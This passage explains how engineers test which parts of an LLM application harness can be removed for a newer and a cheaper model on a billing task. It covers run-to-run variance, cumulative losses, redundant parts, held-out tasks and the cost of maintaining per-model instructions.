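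Next, the engineers choose one part of the harness and run the 200 test tasks three times with it and three times without it, for each model. They start with the parts that use the most tokens or time, because deleting those would save the most. The table shows how removing each part changes the average number of tasks solved.

| Missing part | New model | Cheaper model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
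| Instruction to divide every question into steps | 0 | +1 | Delete it |
| Worked examples of tariff questions | +3 | −8 | Keep it for the cheaper model |
| Reminder to check the billing months | −1 | −6 | Keep it for the cheaper model |
| Second call that reviews the answer | −5 | −9 | Keep it for both |

The supplier's earlier reruns of an unchanged model had a standard deviation of about 2.5 tasks. If that is typical, two averages of three runs can differ by 4 tasks by chance. The engineers therefore can't tell whether the worked examples hurt the new model, though the results do show that the cheaper model needs them.

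Losses too small to notice can add up. If the team deletes ten parts and each deletion makes the application fail one more task, no single comparison will reveal the problem, but the application will solve ten fewer tasks. The engineers should finish by comparing the reduced harness with the original over more runs.

Two parts may also do the same job, so that removing either changes nothing but removing both does harm. To catch this, the engineers should test each deletion with the earlier ones already made. They also need to test on tasks they didn't use to choose the deletions. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, removing a check at the end of the run didn't hurt a small model's performance on the development tasks, but on new tasks the share of runs that delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%.

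The supplier can keep one set of tools, data connections and permissions for both models and add separate instructions for each. Anthropic does something similar when it gives older Claude models a longer prompt. The drawback is that each part has to be tested with each model. With 12 parts and four models, a team has 48 comparisons to make, or 288 runs of the whole eval at six runs each. A company with many models may sensibly leave a part in place for all of them if it is harmless and costs little to run. Jiang and Lesse recommend tuning a harness to one family of models instead of switching between families. That would reduce the work, but the advice also suits a company that sells one family.

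If the supplier can maintain only one version of the harness, it should keep any part that one model clearly needs, unless that part clearly harms another model. If it does, the choice depends on how many customers each model serves and how much its mistakes cost. If the supplier maintains separate versions, the application must switch instructions whenever it switches models. For example, if the new model is unavailable and the application sends difficult bills to the cheaper one, the application must also restore the worked examples and the reminder about billing months.
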